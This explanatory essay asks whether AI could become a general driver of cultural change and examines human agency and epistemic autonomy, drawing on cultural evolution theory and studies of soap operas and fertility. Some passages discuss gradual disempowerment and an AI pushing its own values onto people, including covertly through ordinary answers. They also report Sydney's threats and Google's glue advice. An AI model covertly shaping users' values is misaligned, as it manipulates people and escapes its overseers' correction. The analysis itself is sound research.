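# Could AI become a general driver of cultural change? The evidence, and what it would mean for human agency and epistemic autonomy

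## What culture, agency and epistemic autonomy mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to shape what whole societies believe and value, as well as how they work. Whether it does depends partly on the technology and partly on how culture works, that is, how beliefs and customs arise, how they pass from person to person, and why some of them last. Chatbots, programs that answer questions in ordinary language, have made the question pressing. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), up from 100 million in November 2023, the earliest of the OpenAI figures listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). That is roughly one in seven of the world's eight billion or so people, or somewhat fewer if many people hold two accounts. Google and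 Meta each claim about a billion monthly users for their own assistants, but monthly figures should not be compared with weekly ones, as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warns. Over half of ChatGPT's active users write mostly in a language other than English, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports, and relative growth has been fastest in Africa and Asia.

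Most of what these people ask is mundane. The most common uses in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) are practical guidance, writing and looking for information. By June 2025, about 73% of conversations had nothing to do with work, according to an earlier OpenAI study cited in The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. Estimates of how often people want personal advice vary with the definition. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) finds that about 6% of conversations with the rival chatbot Claude sought personal guidance, but it counts whole conversations and includes health, careers and money. The lowest estimate comes from *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which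 finds 92 requests for advice among 10,000 opening messages, 23 of which involved a conflict between the user's own values.

Even small shares amount to many messages, since 1.9% of 2.5 billion messages a day is about 47 million. None of these shares includes political questions or general moral questions. The answer to a plain request for information, such as what caused a war or what a healthy diet is, can also express a view of the world. So the concrete question is whether a handful of AI systems, by answering such questions for people in well over a hundred countries, change what those societies believe and value.

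### Culture and how it changes

Culture here means the beliefs, values, practices and works that people acquire from others rather than through genetic inheritance. This is close to Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's 2005 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) treats as typical of research on cultural evolution. Their definition covers information that affects behaviour and that people pick up through teaching, imitation and other social learning. The definition here also includes works, such as songs and books, because AI systems now produce them. A cultural variant is one version of a belief, value or practice that competes with others for adoption.

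Children's names show how variants come and go. Suppose that most parents in a town name a first son after his grandfather. One couple introduces variation by taking a name from a television series instead. Transmission happens when neighbours hear the name at the school gate and some remember it when their own child arrives. Selection happens as the television name spreads over twenty years and the grandfathers' names grow rare, perhaps because parents like the sound of the new name or because a popular family used it first.

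People learn from their parents, from other adults of the older generation and from their peers, and culture changes faster when they learn from peers, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. They tend to copy prestigious people and the majority, and they remember some kinds of content, such as gossip and anything emotional, better than others. If the expectant parents ask a chatbot for ten names, the list may include a name nobody has used before, it passes on existing names, and the names at the top are more likely to be chosen than those at the bottom. A single product can therefore introduce new variants, pass on existing ones and influence which are chosen. This is the central idea of the "machine culture" framework, which *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarizes.

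Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin argued in 1999 that culture has no counterpart to biological reproduction or natural selection, and that describing it in evolutionary terms leaves out the power relations that explain cultural change. Most researchers in the field now use "selection" in a weaker sense that survives the objection. They mean that variants become more or less common over time, which researchers can measure and try to explain. This sense is enough for the question about AI, as long as power is considered as a possible reason. It should cover what people keep as well as what they first adopt. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a home cook who learns dozens of recipes but goes on making only a few. Similarly, an opinion that someone picks up from a chatbot and forgets within days has been transmitted, but it hasn't entered the culture in any serious sense.

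### Four tests for a general driver

A general driver of cultural change acts on variation, transmission and selection across many areas of life, and affects the direction of change as well as its speed. This demanding standard consists of four tests, each of which can be met partly or fully.

*Breadth.* A cause that changes vocabulary but not family life, religion or politics is a driver of language change rather than of cultural change in general. Evidence about a single domain, however good, cannot settle whether AI could become a general driver, and much of the evidence covers one domain at a time.

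AI makes a *causal contribution* to a cultural change if the change would have been smaller, or different, without it. AI need not be the only cause, since schooling, migration and older media also continue to shape culture. Because languages and customs change without AI too, researchers need a way to separate its effect from the change that would have happened anyway. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on shifts of meaning in language, sets out to address this problem. Records of AI use do not solve it. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of the people who sought guidance mentioned that they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources, and the company acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead.

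*Direction.* Chatbots change the direction of a culture if it ends up somewhere it would not otherwise have gone. If a country is already moving towards smaller families and chatbots bring it there ten years sooner, they have changed only the speed. A change in direction need not be planned. Cultural drift is change in shared values that nobody chose, whether or not anyone benefits. An engineered norm is a shared norm that some party brought about by design, using means that do not depend on the agreement of the people bound by it. A deliberately formed norm is one that those people could examine, contest and revise as it took shape.

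*Persistence after exposure ends.* *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) uses an experiment and a simulation to study when machines turn from tools into drivers of lasting cultural change. It concludes that human populations can preserve problem-solving strategies that machines discovered if, among other conditions, people can learn the strategy, pass it on and recognize its advantage. Values may well behave differently, because people can tell from the score that a strategy works, but moral views have no score. Persistence matters even if people never stop using chatbots, because an effect that people have begun to teach one another is much harder to undo than one that needs constant renewal and disappears when the model changes.

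No single kind of evidence addresses all four tests. Theory and formal models can show that a mechanism is coherent and what follows if its assumptions hold. The history of earlier media can show how large and lasting comparable effects have been. Experiments can show that contact with AI causes a change, usually a short-term one on a single topic. Records of use can show what large numbers of people ask AI. Audits, in which researchers put fixed questions to AI systems, can show what values the answers express, but not whether anyone adopts them.

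### Agency, epistemic autonomy and pluralism

Human agency is people's capacity to direct their lives and institutions by their own choices, alone or together. Computer scientists often use a less demanding definition. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) define an agent as anything that acts on its environment to realize goals in the light of its beliefs, which software can do. Human agency also requires that the choices be the person's own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail with the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead them to think the forest is scrubland, or press them into ranking economic need above a landscape they care about. Or they might see the facts clearly and value the forest, but run short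 of time and ask the assistant to draft a public comment, which then misstates their position. In this last case their beliefs and values are intact, but the action is no longer their own. Losing a skill need not reduce agency, since most people who use satellite navigation can't steer by the stars but still get where they want to go.

Epistemic autonomy is a person's capacity to form, test and revise beliefs by their own reasoning, including reasoned choices about whom to trust. Nobody has time to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts, as Marchal and colleagues stress, and a definition that demanded self-reliance would leave no one autonomous. Philosophers dispute what else autonomy requires. A patient exercises epistemic autonomy by trusting a doctor after asking about her training and record, but not by trusting her because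 she sounds sure of herself. Having true beliefs doesn't prove that a person has this capacity. Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered when their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, and state that they are measuring outcomes, not capacities. Someone who accepts every answer from a reliable chatbot and has lost the habit of checking may be doing fine by that measure, but their epistemic autonomy has still declined, which will matter when the chatbot is wrong.

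Pluralism is the lasting coexistence of different values and worldviews, and also the view that this coexistence is worth protecting. It is a property of populations, so interviewing one person cannot reveal its loss. It can also decline within groups but survive between them, as when people conform to the majority of their own group, so a study that measures only one level will miss what happens at the other. Homogenization is a fall in the differences between people or groups in expression, ideas or values. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which one set of beliefs or values dominates and has become very hard to change.

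One of these three goods can decline while the others hold. If a city's residents reason carefully and disagree openly, but software that no official can overrule sets the budget, they have less agency but keep their epistemic autonomy and pluralism. Several religious communities could each take their facts from a chatbot tuned to their own tradition and stop asking whether it deserves their trust. They would lose their epistemic autonomy, though they would still run their own schools and differ from one another. Pluralism can shrink through good argument alone, as when two regions with opposite inheritance rules debate for a generation and freely settle on one. The three goods are not fully independent, since people who choose based on facts they cannot check have only limited agency. But the distinction matters in practice because chatbots tuned to each tradition are a plausible remedy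 for homogenization that does nothing for epistemic autonomy.

### How chatbots and recommenders get their tendencies

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text and is the basis of chatbots. It acquires its dispositions in stages. A company first trains the model on an enormous body of text, mainly by making it predict what comes next, and the model picks up the opinions and habits of that text along with the grammar. The company then fine-tunes the model. In the method that Sharma and colleagues describe as common, people judge the model's answers, the company trains a second model to predict those judgements, and further training uses the second model's scores to make answers that people would have rated highly more likely. Companies have since added judgements by AI. For instance, Anthropic had Claude write two answers to each of a set of invented scenarios while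 a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave.

The values in an answer can therefore come from the people who wrote the training text, the raters, or the staff who drafted the constitution, and users can't easily tell which. Human ratings can also reward agreement and flattery over accuracy, a fault researchers call sycophancy. They mostly record what pleases someone now, which may not be what serves them later.

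A recommender algorithm usually ranks posts, videos or songs that others have made, rather than creating its own. It typically gathers candidate items for each user and estimates from past behaviour how likely that user is to click on each one, watch it through or share it. It then combines these estimates into one score, using weights the company has chosen, and puts the highest-scoring items first. In terms of cultural evolution, it mainly affects transmission and selection. Operators may have to trade engagement against the diversity of what gets passed on, which *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) raises as an open question.

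Both kinds of system also learn from the people who use them. Clicks on a feed train its later rankings, and text that people wrote with a chatbot's help can end up in the training data of later chatbots. This creates a feedback loop in which models learn from people they have already influenced. After a few rounds, agreement between a model and its users is weak evidence about which of them changed to match the other.

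## Theoretical arguments that AI could drive cultural change

A chatbot that learns from people it has already influenced could change a culture, or it could just repeat people's existing views back to them. Theorists who expect change give different reasons. Some observe that machines now take part in cultural variation, transmission and selection. Others fear that culture will stop depending on people, or that someone will use AI to change values on purpose. Still others compare AI models with print and markets, which transformed societies without having aims. These arguments are compatible, but they rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

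### Machines in variation, transmission and selection

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI will transform cultural evolution because it is now altering variation, transmission and selection, and culture changes quickly and deeply when big shifts in these three processes coincide. Its historical example is Europe between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder arrived from China and changed warfare, which the paper counts as new variation. Gutenberg's press changed transmission, and a revived taste for Classical ideals changed selection.

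The paper's main example of variation is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 it won four games out of five against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone further from the edge than players had for centuries thought advisable at that stage. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there. It had first learned from records of human games, then played against itself and kept what worked. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human records and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days.

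Professional Go play hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved abruptly after AlphaGo's victory. Some of the improvement came from copying AI moves, but AlphaGo's innovations also led to further human ones, as players began to make moves that differed from both earlier human play and AlphaGo's. This is unusually good evidence that AI helped cause the change, because the source of the influence is known and the earlier trend was flat. However, the quality of play was measured using an open-source program related to AlphaGo Zero, so part of the measured gain could reflect that people now play more like such programs.

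AI could affect how culture is transmitted because chatbots can serve as "cultural models", the field's term for those from whom others learn. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast language models with AlphaGo because language models mainly reproduce what people have already written. That can help preserve culture. A chatbot can store knowledge as a book does and also answer a learner's questions about it, and people have used language models to help revive dying languages. But these models handle languages with little training text badly, so small communities that let a chatbot edit their writing could lose some of its distinctive features.

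The argument that AI could influence cultural selection is based on recommender systems. Collaborative filtering, a common technique, suggests a book to one customer because another customer with similar taste in films and music liked it. Recommenders also suggest people to follow, which changes whom a user learns from later. On X, formerly Twitter, these suggestions favoured accounts that were already the most popular.

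These cases come from three different technologies, and none of them shows a machine acting on all three processes for the same belief or custom. Brinkmann and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the technologies are merging. The chatbot that suggests names to expectant parents supports their answer. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes the same convergence, in which automated filtering combines with automated writing and people's growing dependence on AI completes a feedback loop. Even so, the argument gives much stronger grounds for expecting culture to change than for predicting how. Brinkmann and colleagues present their table of possible effects as "tentative conjectures", and several entries include opposite outcomes. AI may help people take part in creative work or crowd them out of it, and it may amplify or reduce existing biases.

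People still choose which AI outputs to adopt, as Go players did when they studied AlphaGo's games. They also choose which machines to use, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* emphasizes that human preferences therefore shape what AI becomes. How much protection these choices give depends on what people can judge, and few customs can be scored as a game of Go can. Someone who adopts a chatbot's view of how strictly to raise a child may wait twenty years for the result and still not know what caused it. When people cannot judge the outcome, they will tend to pick the answers that sound right. Brinkmann and colleagues list "highly believable myths" among the possible consequences of training models on human ratings.

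Nor is it certain that AI will speed culture up. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that reliance on generative AI makes people's attempts more alike, and that this can slow the accumulation of knowledge over generations. The paper extends a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most fall short, but a few surpass the original by luck or insight, and the next generation copies them. In Henrich's original version, average skill changes in each generation by

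Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α measures how far copies typically fall short, β measures how widely the results vary, and N is the number of learners. Suppose that α is 7, β is 1 and there are 1,000 learners. Skill then rises by about 0.5 per generation. If AI narrows the variation by only a tenth, so that β is 0.9, skill falls by about 0.3 instead. A patient AI tutor could also reduce α, however, and if that fell by a tenth as well, skill would rise again by about 0.4. So whether AI speeds up or slows down this kind of progress depends on whether it improves teaching more than it narrows experiment.

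### A culture that no longer needs people

Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether the change will be good or bad. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect harm. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps, without AI suddenly seizing power. Their argument about "misaligned culture" is roughly as follows.

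1. Beliefs and customs have always needed human hosts, people who remember them, practise them and teach them to others.
2. Variants that ruined their hosts therefore tended to die out with them, and this kept culture roughly compatible with human welfare.
3. AI can replace people in every cultural role, including author, performer, critic, teacher, companion and audience.
4. As it does so, the check weakens, and variants that harm people can spread further and last longer.

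The third premise separates AI from earlier inventions. A printing press copies a pamphlet, but a person has to write it and another has to read it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling the earlier dependence on people a "weak but real guardrail" and adding that people may not notice when they have lost it.

Ordinary incentives favour the replacement, so nobody needs to plan it. AI is cheap, available at any hour and able to adapt to each user. A magazine that pays illustrators has to compete with one that generates its pictures. A teenager who wants to talk at three in the morning can turn to a companion program when most friends are asleep. People who avoid AI may be worse off, as a freelance translator is when clients come to expect AI prices. Each of these decisions to use AI can make sense for the person making it, but together they shrink the share of culture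 that people make for one another.

The selection pressures change too. A folk tale survives if people enjoy and can remember it. When models learn from text that other models wrote, a passage survives if it enters the training data and models readily reproduce it. Neither condition depends much on whether the passage is good for anyone. People still influence what survives through what they buy, but a companion program can succeed commercially by exploiting loneliness as well as by relieving it.

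Kulveit and colleagues also expect cultural change to accelerate. People take years to learn a trade or a belief system and see its consequences, whereas a model can produce thousands of variations on a message in a day. Communities would then have less time to notice that an idea is harming them before it spreads widely. This is compatible with the slowdown in Henrich's model, because fashions can change quickly while useful knowledge accumulates slowly.

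Their early example is Sydney, the internal code name of a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. In long conversations the chatbot used that name and produced threats and declarations of love. Users published the transcripts and journalists wrote about them. Later models learned from that text, and some can imitate the persona. A cultural variant had passed from one AI system to others. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating, and Microsoft suppressed the behaviour in its own product within days by limiting the length of conversations. So the case doesn't show that a variant can spread between AI systems when people have no interest in it, let alone when its spread harms them.

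### The Xhosa prophecy and its critics

Jan Kulveit returned to the argument in a February 2026 essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. The title refers to a prophecy made in 1856 by Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa. She said that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, about 40,000 people starved, and the belief did not survive the disaster.

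Kulveit compares the spread of ideas to a trade-off in epidemiology. A disease that kills its hosts too quickly spreads poorly, and he argues that the same is true of an idea. The trade-off doesn't hold when a virus lives mainly in one species and occasionally infects another, because the virus can kill the second species without hurting its own chances of spreading. If ideas came to live mainly in AI systems, people would be in the position of the second species. He doesn't expect mass suicide to be the typical result, and finds it more plausible that ideas would persuade people to pour resources into spreading them further. His examples, given in the discussion below the essay, include a belief that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and a culture that restricts people's freedom step by step in the name of preventing harm.

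Kulveit's present-day example is less alarming. In May 2024 Google's AI told users to add glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, a suggestion that came from an eleven-year-old Reddit joke. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article when they recommended an eighth of a cup of glue. This is the kind of loop Kulveit describes. But the idea spread because it was funny, and human judgement kept it from doing harm, as hardly anyone ate the pizza.

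Readers of the essay raised better objections. One pointed out that the Xhosa survived and now number more than nine million. After the famine, nearly 30,000 of them registered for labour in the Cape Colony. The Xhosa presumably stopped believing the prophecy because the survivors saw that it had failed. This matters for the theory because AI may affect a check that depends on people noticing harm differently from one that depends on their deaths.

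The same reader objected that the argument would also predict that the world's culture should have evolved to destroy the Xhosa, since most ideas do not need Xhosa minds to spread, and this has not happened. Another reader replied that when ideas do not depend on a group, the result is indifference to that group rather than hostility. Kulveit can accept this, since indifference to human welfare would be dangerous enough if AI systems controlled a large share of what people depend on. But he must then also assume that ideas which draw resources away from people spread better than ideas which leave them alone. One commenter doubted this, suggesting that the ideas that spread best among language models might be whatever models repeat most readily, however strange, and that these need not concern people at all.

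The host argument also makes past cultures seem safer than they were. Chinese elixirs of immortality poisoned people for centuries, as a commenter noted, and handwashing became common only recently. There was never much of a check on harm that arrived slowly or had an obscure cause. Kulveit himself allows that an ideology can do well by directing its violence at outsiders, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the old safeguard was imperfect. A "roughly compatible" culture could include slavery and holy war. The second premise supports only the narrower claim that no community's beliefs could stay so destructive that nobody was left to hold them.

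Tom Davidson, who criticizes other parts of the paper, accepts a version of this floor in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that culture has had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but would no longer have to once AI made human labour obsolete. On this reading, the danger is mostly still to come and grows as employers, armies and states stop needing people. The number of people who chat with AI today is a poor measure of it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress, so anyone who doubts that AI will keep improving has a reason to doubt the conclusion.

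Several critics believe people would keep enough power to protect themselves. One argued that as long as governments hold elections and citizens own property, a bad culture might lead people to spend their wealth foolishly, but that this is a familiar problem and not a catastrophe. Kulveit answers that if the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle. People vote and spend according to their values, so votes and money are no defence if those values have changed. This is the strongest part of his case, but it requires that AI can change values that much, which the analogy with viruses cannot establish.

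### Was culture already adrift?

The economist Robin Hanson holds that the process that once eliminated harmful cultures broke down long before chatbots. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that a culture avoids becoming harmful only if it has enough variety and selection to keep up with a changing environment and with its own random changes. Three hundred years ago, in his account, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that resisted change. War, famine and disease destroyed those that went badly wrong, and neighbouring cultures replaced them. Today the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, elites everywhere share much the same culture, and cultures rarely die.

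Some behaviour is not at risk, because people can soon see whether it works. For example, people who want to catch more fish can copy whoever catches the most. *i fear maladaptive culture* sets out when this kind of correction fails: when people can't link a custom to its results, when the community punishes those who deviate, when norms change quickly, and when reasoning plays little part in the change. Hanson thinks that norms about marriage, family and status now meet all four. In *Old Folks See Culture Change* he lists changes he has seen in his lifetime, including later marriage, more intensive parenting, the decline of religion and patriotism, and wider acceptance of homosexuality. He writes that nobody was in charge of choosing these changes beforehand or evaluating them afterwards.

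Hanson's chief evidence that the drift is harmful is the worldwide fall in fertility, but this evidence is open to dispute. A commenter on his blog attributes the fall mainly to economics, as women's earnings rose and children became less useful as workers, and denies that Japan's birth rate fell because the Japanese wanted to copy the West. Hanson also relies heavily on selection between whole cultures, which *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* places at the start of his reasoning. The strength of such selection is uncertain. He also uses "adaptive" to mean able to persist and multiply, so a free and prosperous society with few children may be less adaptive than one that many people would gladly leave.

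Even so, Hanson's account weakens the argument about hosts. If communities stopped dying of their bad ideas generations ago, AI cannot take much of that protection away. The remaining check is that people try a custom, see what happens to those who follow it, and drop it if it hurts. AI could weaken this check if it came between people and the evidence, or strengthen it by making the evidence easier to find. Hanson doesn't count on AI to restore the lost selection pressure on culture. He thinks it would add to that pressure only if AIs were free to evolve their own cultures independently of human ones, which is close to the situation Kulveit fears.

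### Changing values on purpose

The changes described so far could happen without anyone intending them. But a government, a company, a religious movement or an AI system might also deliberately try to change what people value. People who try this need persuasion tools, which are programs that help change other people's minds. The idea and many of the tools predate ChatGPT. Campaigns already test their messages on small groups, and feeds already determine which news people see. Language models add chatbots that argue directly with the people they target, and programs that coach human persuaders on what to say next.

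One argument is that persuasion improves with data and practice, and that AI can get far more of both than any preacher or advertiser. A person may learn from a few thousand conversations in a lifetime, while software can learn from millions and measure the result of each. If so, whoever controls the best tools could change a society's values. Even a small advantage would matter if it compounded. If each convert to an idea wins over one more person, the number of new converts stays the same each round. If a tool raises the average to 1.1 people per convert, the twentieth round brings in almost seven times as many converts as the starting round.

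Compounding of this kind soon meets opponents who have their own tools. The effects of rival systems could cancel out, and people could grow warier, as they have of spam and junk mail. If every side argued more skilfully, more people might even come to believe what is true. But the effects cancel out only if the rivals are similarly strong and push in different directions, and neither condition is guaranteed. A large movement has more money and data than a small one, so good tools may make big ideologies bigger and help their leaders prevent splits. Rival systems also wouldn't offset each other on points where they agree.

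*Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024), a post by the AI researcher Katja Grace, argues that an AI acting for itself could do better by promoting unusual values openly than by hiding them until it could seize power, as is commonly assumed in discussions of AI risk. The AI she considers is articulate and tireless but unable to take over the world. It could still spread its values because human tastes and values shift anyway, at least on the surface. People have wanted eleven children in one era and cat-shaped cushions in another. Her example is an AI that wants there to be red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag, launch an emoji or coin a slang word. If it talked to billions of people a day, it could also mention its preference as though everyone shared it, or imply that admired people did.

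Grace argues that a small chance of controlling everything may be worth less than a good chance of changing a little, and she sees no special bonus for taking over entirely. She infers that powerful attempts to change human values may come before any AI is capable of seizing power. She doubts that this has to be bad, since everyone gains if people enjoy using symbols that gratify an AI's obscure tastes. A commenter replied that whether such influence is harmful depends on how much the AI wants. Red stripes on a few flags are harmless, but an AI that wanted people to spend all their time painting stripes would not be.

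Her argument depends on an AI having stable values of its own and the freedom to act on them, and it is least plausible when the AI promotes those values openly. A company that noticed its chatbot promoting stripes would retrain it, and competitors would advertise one that didn't promote them. An AI that let its values shape a billion ordinary answers without stating them would be harder to catch, but it would no longer be acting openly. Human operators face fewer obstacles because the people who direct a system's training already have values and authority, so there is no need to assume that the software has goals of its own.

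### Technologies without aims

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans place large models in the same family as writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, which all let people use what other people know. They think that talk of AI as an agent misses what is important about it. Their clearest example is a market price, which condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number that a buyer can act on without understanding any of those facts. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

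The argument has two premises. The first is that technologies that reorganize what a society knows have had profound effects, as eighteenth-century printing did on the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. The second is that large models are such technologies, because they summarize an enormous body of human writing and can recombine it on request. The models may therefore have profound effects too, even if they have no desires. A bureaucracy has none either, yet it changes how people live because its categories determine who counts as married, employed or disabled.

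Farrell and colleagues concede that classing large models as a cultural technology is little guide to how much they will change culture. Wikipedia is a new cultural technology whose effects may have been limited, and steam power changed culture without being a cultural technology. The comparison with print, markets and bureaucracies makes a large effect plausible but does not show that it is probable. Farrell and colleagues write that nobody yet knows whether large models will matter as much as those did.

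It does suggest that AI could make culture more uniform, though. Large models are most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare or new. A user with an unusual dialect or family arrangement will get worse answers than a typical user, and may find it easier to write and think like everyone else. The sociologist Max Weber feared that bureaucracy would standardize life in this way, whereas John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would acquaint people with other ways of living. Farrell and colleagues see both possibilities in AI. They propose building groups of models that represent different perspectives and debate one another. Ordinary competition between companies would not have the same effect, because their products would all favour what is common.

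Societies also restrained the earlier technologies, developing editors, peer review and libel laws for print and deposit insurance for banking. Farrell and colleagues stress that these institutions worked unevenly, needed constant revision and came about only through sustained effort. This history gives some reason to hope that societies can restrain AI too, but they may not, particularly if AI spreads faster than legislatures and professions can respond.

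The claim that large models are not agents has held up less well than the rest of the argument. Farrell and colleagues judged in March 2025 that AI systems were far from matching the human ability to act on the world, learn from the results and set new goals. Evans has since co-written *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, which describes AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture. The paper includes agentic systems, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as part of AI's public face, but still warns against treating them as humanlike minds. This change does not undermine the argument from print and markets, which does not depend on the models being passive. More capable agents would add the dangers that Kulveit and Grace describe.

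### Observations that would separate the arguments

If AI changed a society's values, the result would fit all of these arguments, so the useful evidence is on points where their predictions differ. The strongest support for Brinkmann and colleagues' argument would be a counterpart to Move 37 in morals or custom, meaning a norm that first appeared in a machine's output, that people then taught to one another, and that survived among people who had no contact with the machine. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* implies that such cases should cluster where people can see that the new variant works better. If machine-made novelties lasted only in games, engineering and science, AI's influence would be too narrow to make it a general driver of cultural change.

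If the argument about hosts is right, people who learn that a practice harms those who adopt it should abandon it more slowly when it circulates mainly through AI systems than when it circulates mainly from person to person. Kulveit's argument would gain support if, for example, a dangerous diet popularised by chatbots kept its following after reports of illness because the chatbots went on recommending it and explained the illnesses away. If the diet instead lost its following as quickly as one from a magazine would have, that would be evidence against the argument.

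If a company deliberately revises its model to favour a certain view, its users should shift towards that view, but users of a rival product should not. If Farrell and colleagues are right that models draw people towards what is typical of the training text, that shift should appear among users of every company's products. It should be smaller where strong editors, schools or professional bodies stand between the model and the public.

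Hanson's account predicts that norms will keep changing at about the same pace even where people hardly use AI. This is hard to check because groups that avoid new technology, such as the Amish, differ from their neighbours in many other ways, and because people who never use a chatbot still copy those who do. Trends that began before chatbots are easier to test against. If a trend in family size or religious belief continues as before after most of a country has adopted AI, AI has probably not altered its direction.

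Language may offer the first clean measurements of AI's effect on culture, because it leaves a dated written record. Word meanings usually shift through what linguists call an invisible hand, in which millions of people choose their words for their own reasons and nobody intends the overall result. *Technohybridism* treats AI-generated text as a new contributor to this process, with people and institutions still deciding which usages become normal. A finding that AI had changed a word's meaning would support Brinkmann and colleagues' argument in one domain. It would have little bearing on Kulveit's argument unless the new meaning spread despite serving nobody.

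Researchers increasingly use AI models to measure culture. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* proposes an "uncertainty principle" for this work, by analogy with the one in physics: the more precisely models can describe a culture, the worse they become at forecasting where it will go, because the same models are now changing it. This is a conjecture, but a model trained on text written with AI's help cannot easily show what people would have written without it. Surveys and writings from before late 2022 are therefore especially valuable as a baseline, and researchers cannot go back and run more surveys.

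## What earlier media and ranking algorithms did to values

Research on television and print has a baseline that research on AI lacks, because both technologies reached some places years before others. For example, a television signal might reach one district in 1975 and a similar district in 1985. A recession or a new law in between would affect both, so if births fell faster in the first district during that decade, television would be a plausible reason. Comparing each district with its own past also removes lasting differences, such as one being richer. This reasoning fails if the broadcaster favoured districts where births were already falling faster, so researchers check whether births followed the same trend in both districts before the signal came.

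### Television in Brazil and India

Brazil's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at that year's birth rates, fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government had no population control policy, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal. Over the same decades, the television network Rede Globo spread across the country with its hugely popular evening soap operas, or novelas. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) coded 115 novelas broadcast between 1965 and 1999. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one.

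Globo's signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 districts in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and about 3,150 in 1991. Governments gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, so the signal is less likely to have followed trends in births. But Globo reached the more developed areas first, where families were already smaller. Adjusting only for the national trend, La Ferrara and colleagues found that women in districts with the signal had on average 0.3 fewer children than women elsewhere. When they compared each district with its own past, the difference shrank to about 0.03, so about nine-tenths of the apparent effect came from differences between the districts.

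A second analysis used a 5% sample of the 1991 census to reconstruct the years in which individual women gave birth. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes the final estimates from the published paper, which found that Globo's signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average. That is about 95 women in a thousand having a baby that year instead of 100. An extra 1.6 years of schooling for women had a similar effect. The signal accounts for about 7% of the national fall in fertility.

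Births began to fall only after the signal arrived, and they stayed lower over the ten years that La Ferrara and colleagues tracked. The effect was strongest among poorer and less educated women, and among women over 25, who were mostly deciding whether to stop having children.

It is harder to show that the novelas themselves mattered, rather than television in general. In places that received Globo, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular baby names included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, against 8.5% elsewhere. Births fell more among women close in age to that year's heroines. A rival network that relied on imported programmes had no detectable effect. La Ferrara and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because Globo's signal and Globo's programmes always arrived together.

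Nobody seems to have planned the effect on family size. Some of the writers were in political trouble with the military regime and used their plots to promote new ideas, including women's independence, but the novelas did not explicitly address family planning. The fictional families were small partly because a typical plot revolved around four or five of them and the cast had to stay manageable. Tens of millions of viewers therefore saw small families presented as part of the good life, which supports the view that a medium can change values without anyone intending it. The evidence that the novelas changed the direction of the trend is weaker, since Brazilian families were already shrinking and Globo may only have hastened the decline. Districts also kept the signal once they had it, so the data can't show what would have happened if exposure had ended.

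*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) followed the same people in rural India for three years and measured their opinions, whereas the Brazilian census had recorded births but not opinions. After cable television arrived, women were less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife or that they wanted their next child to be a boy. They also reported more say in household decisions. In a 2007 working paper, Jensen and Oster estimated that some of these effects were about as large as those of five years of education. The survey covered 2,700 households in 180 villages, but the estimates depend on the 21 villages that got cable during the study.

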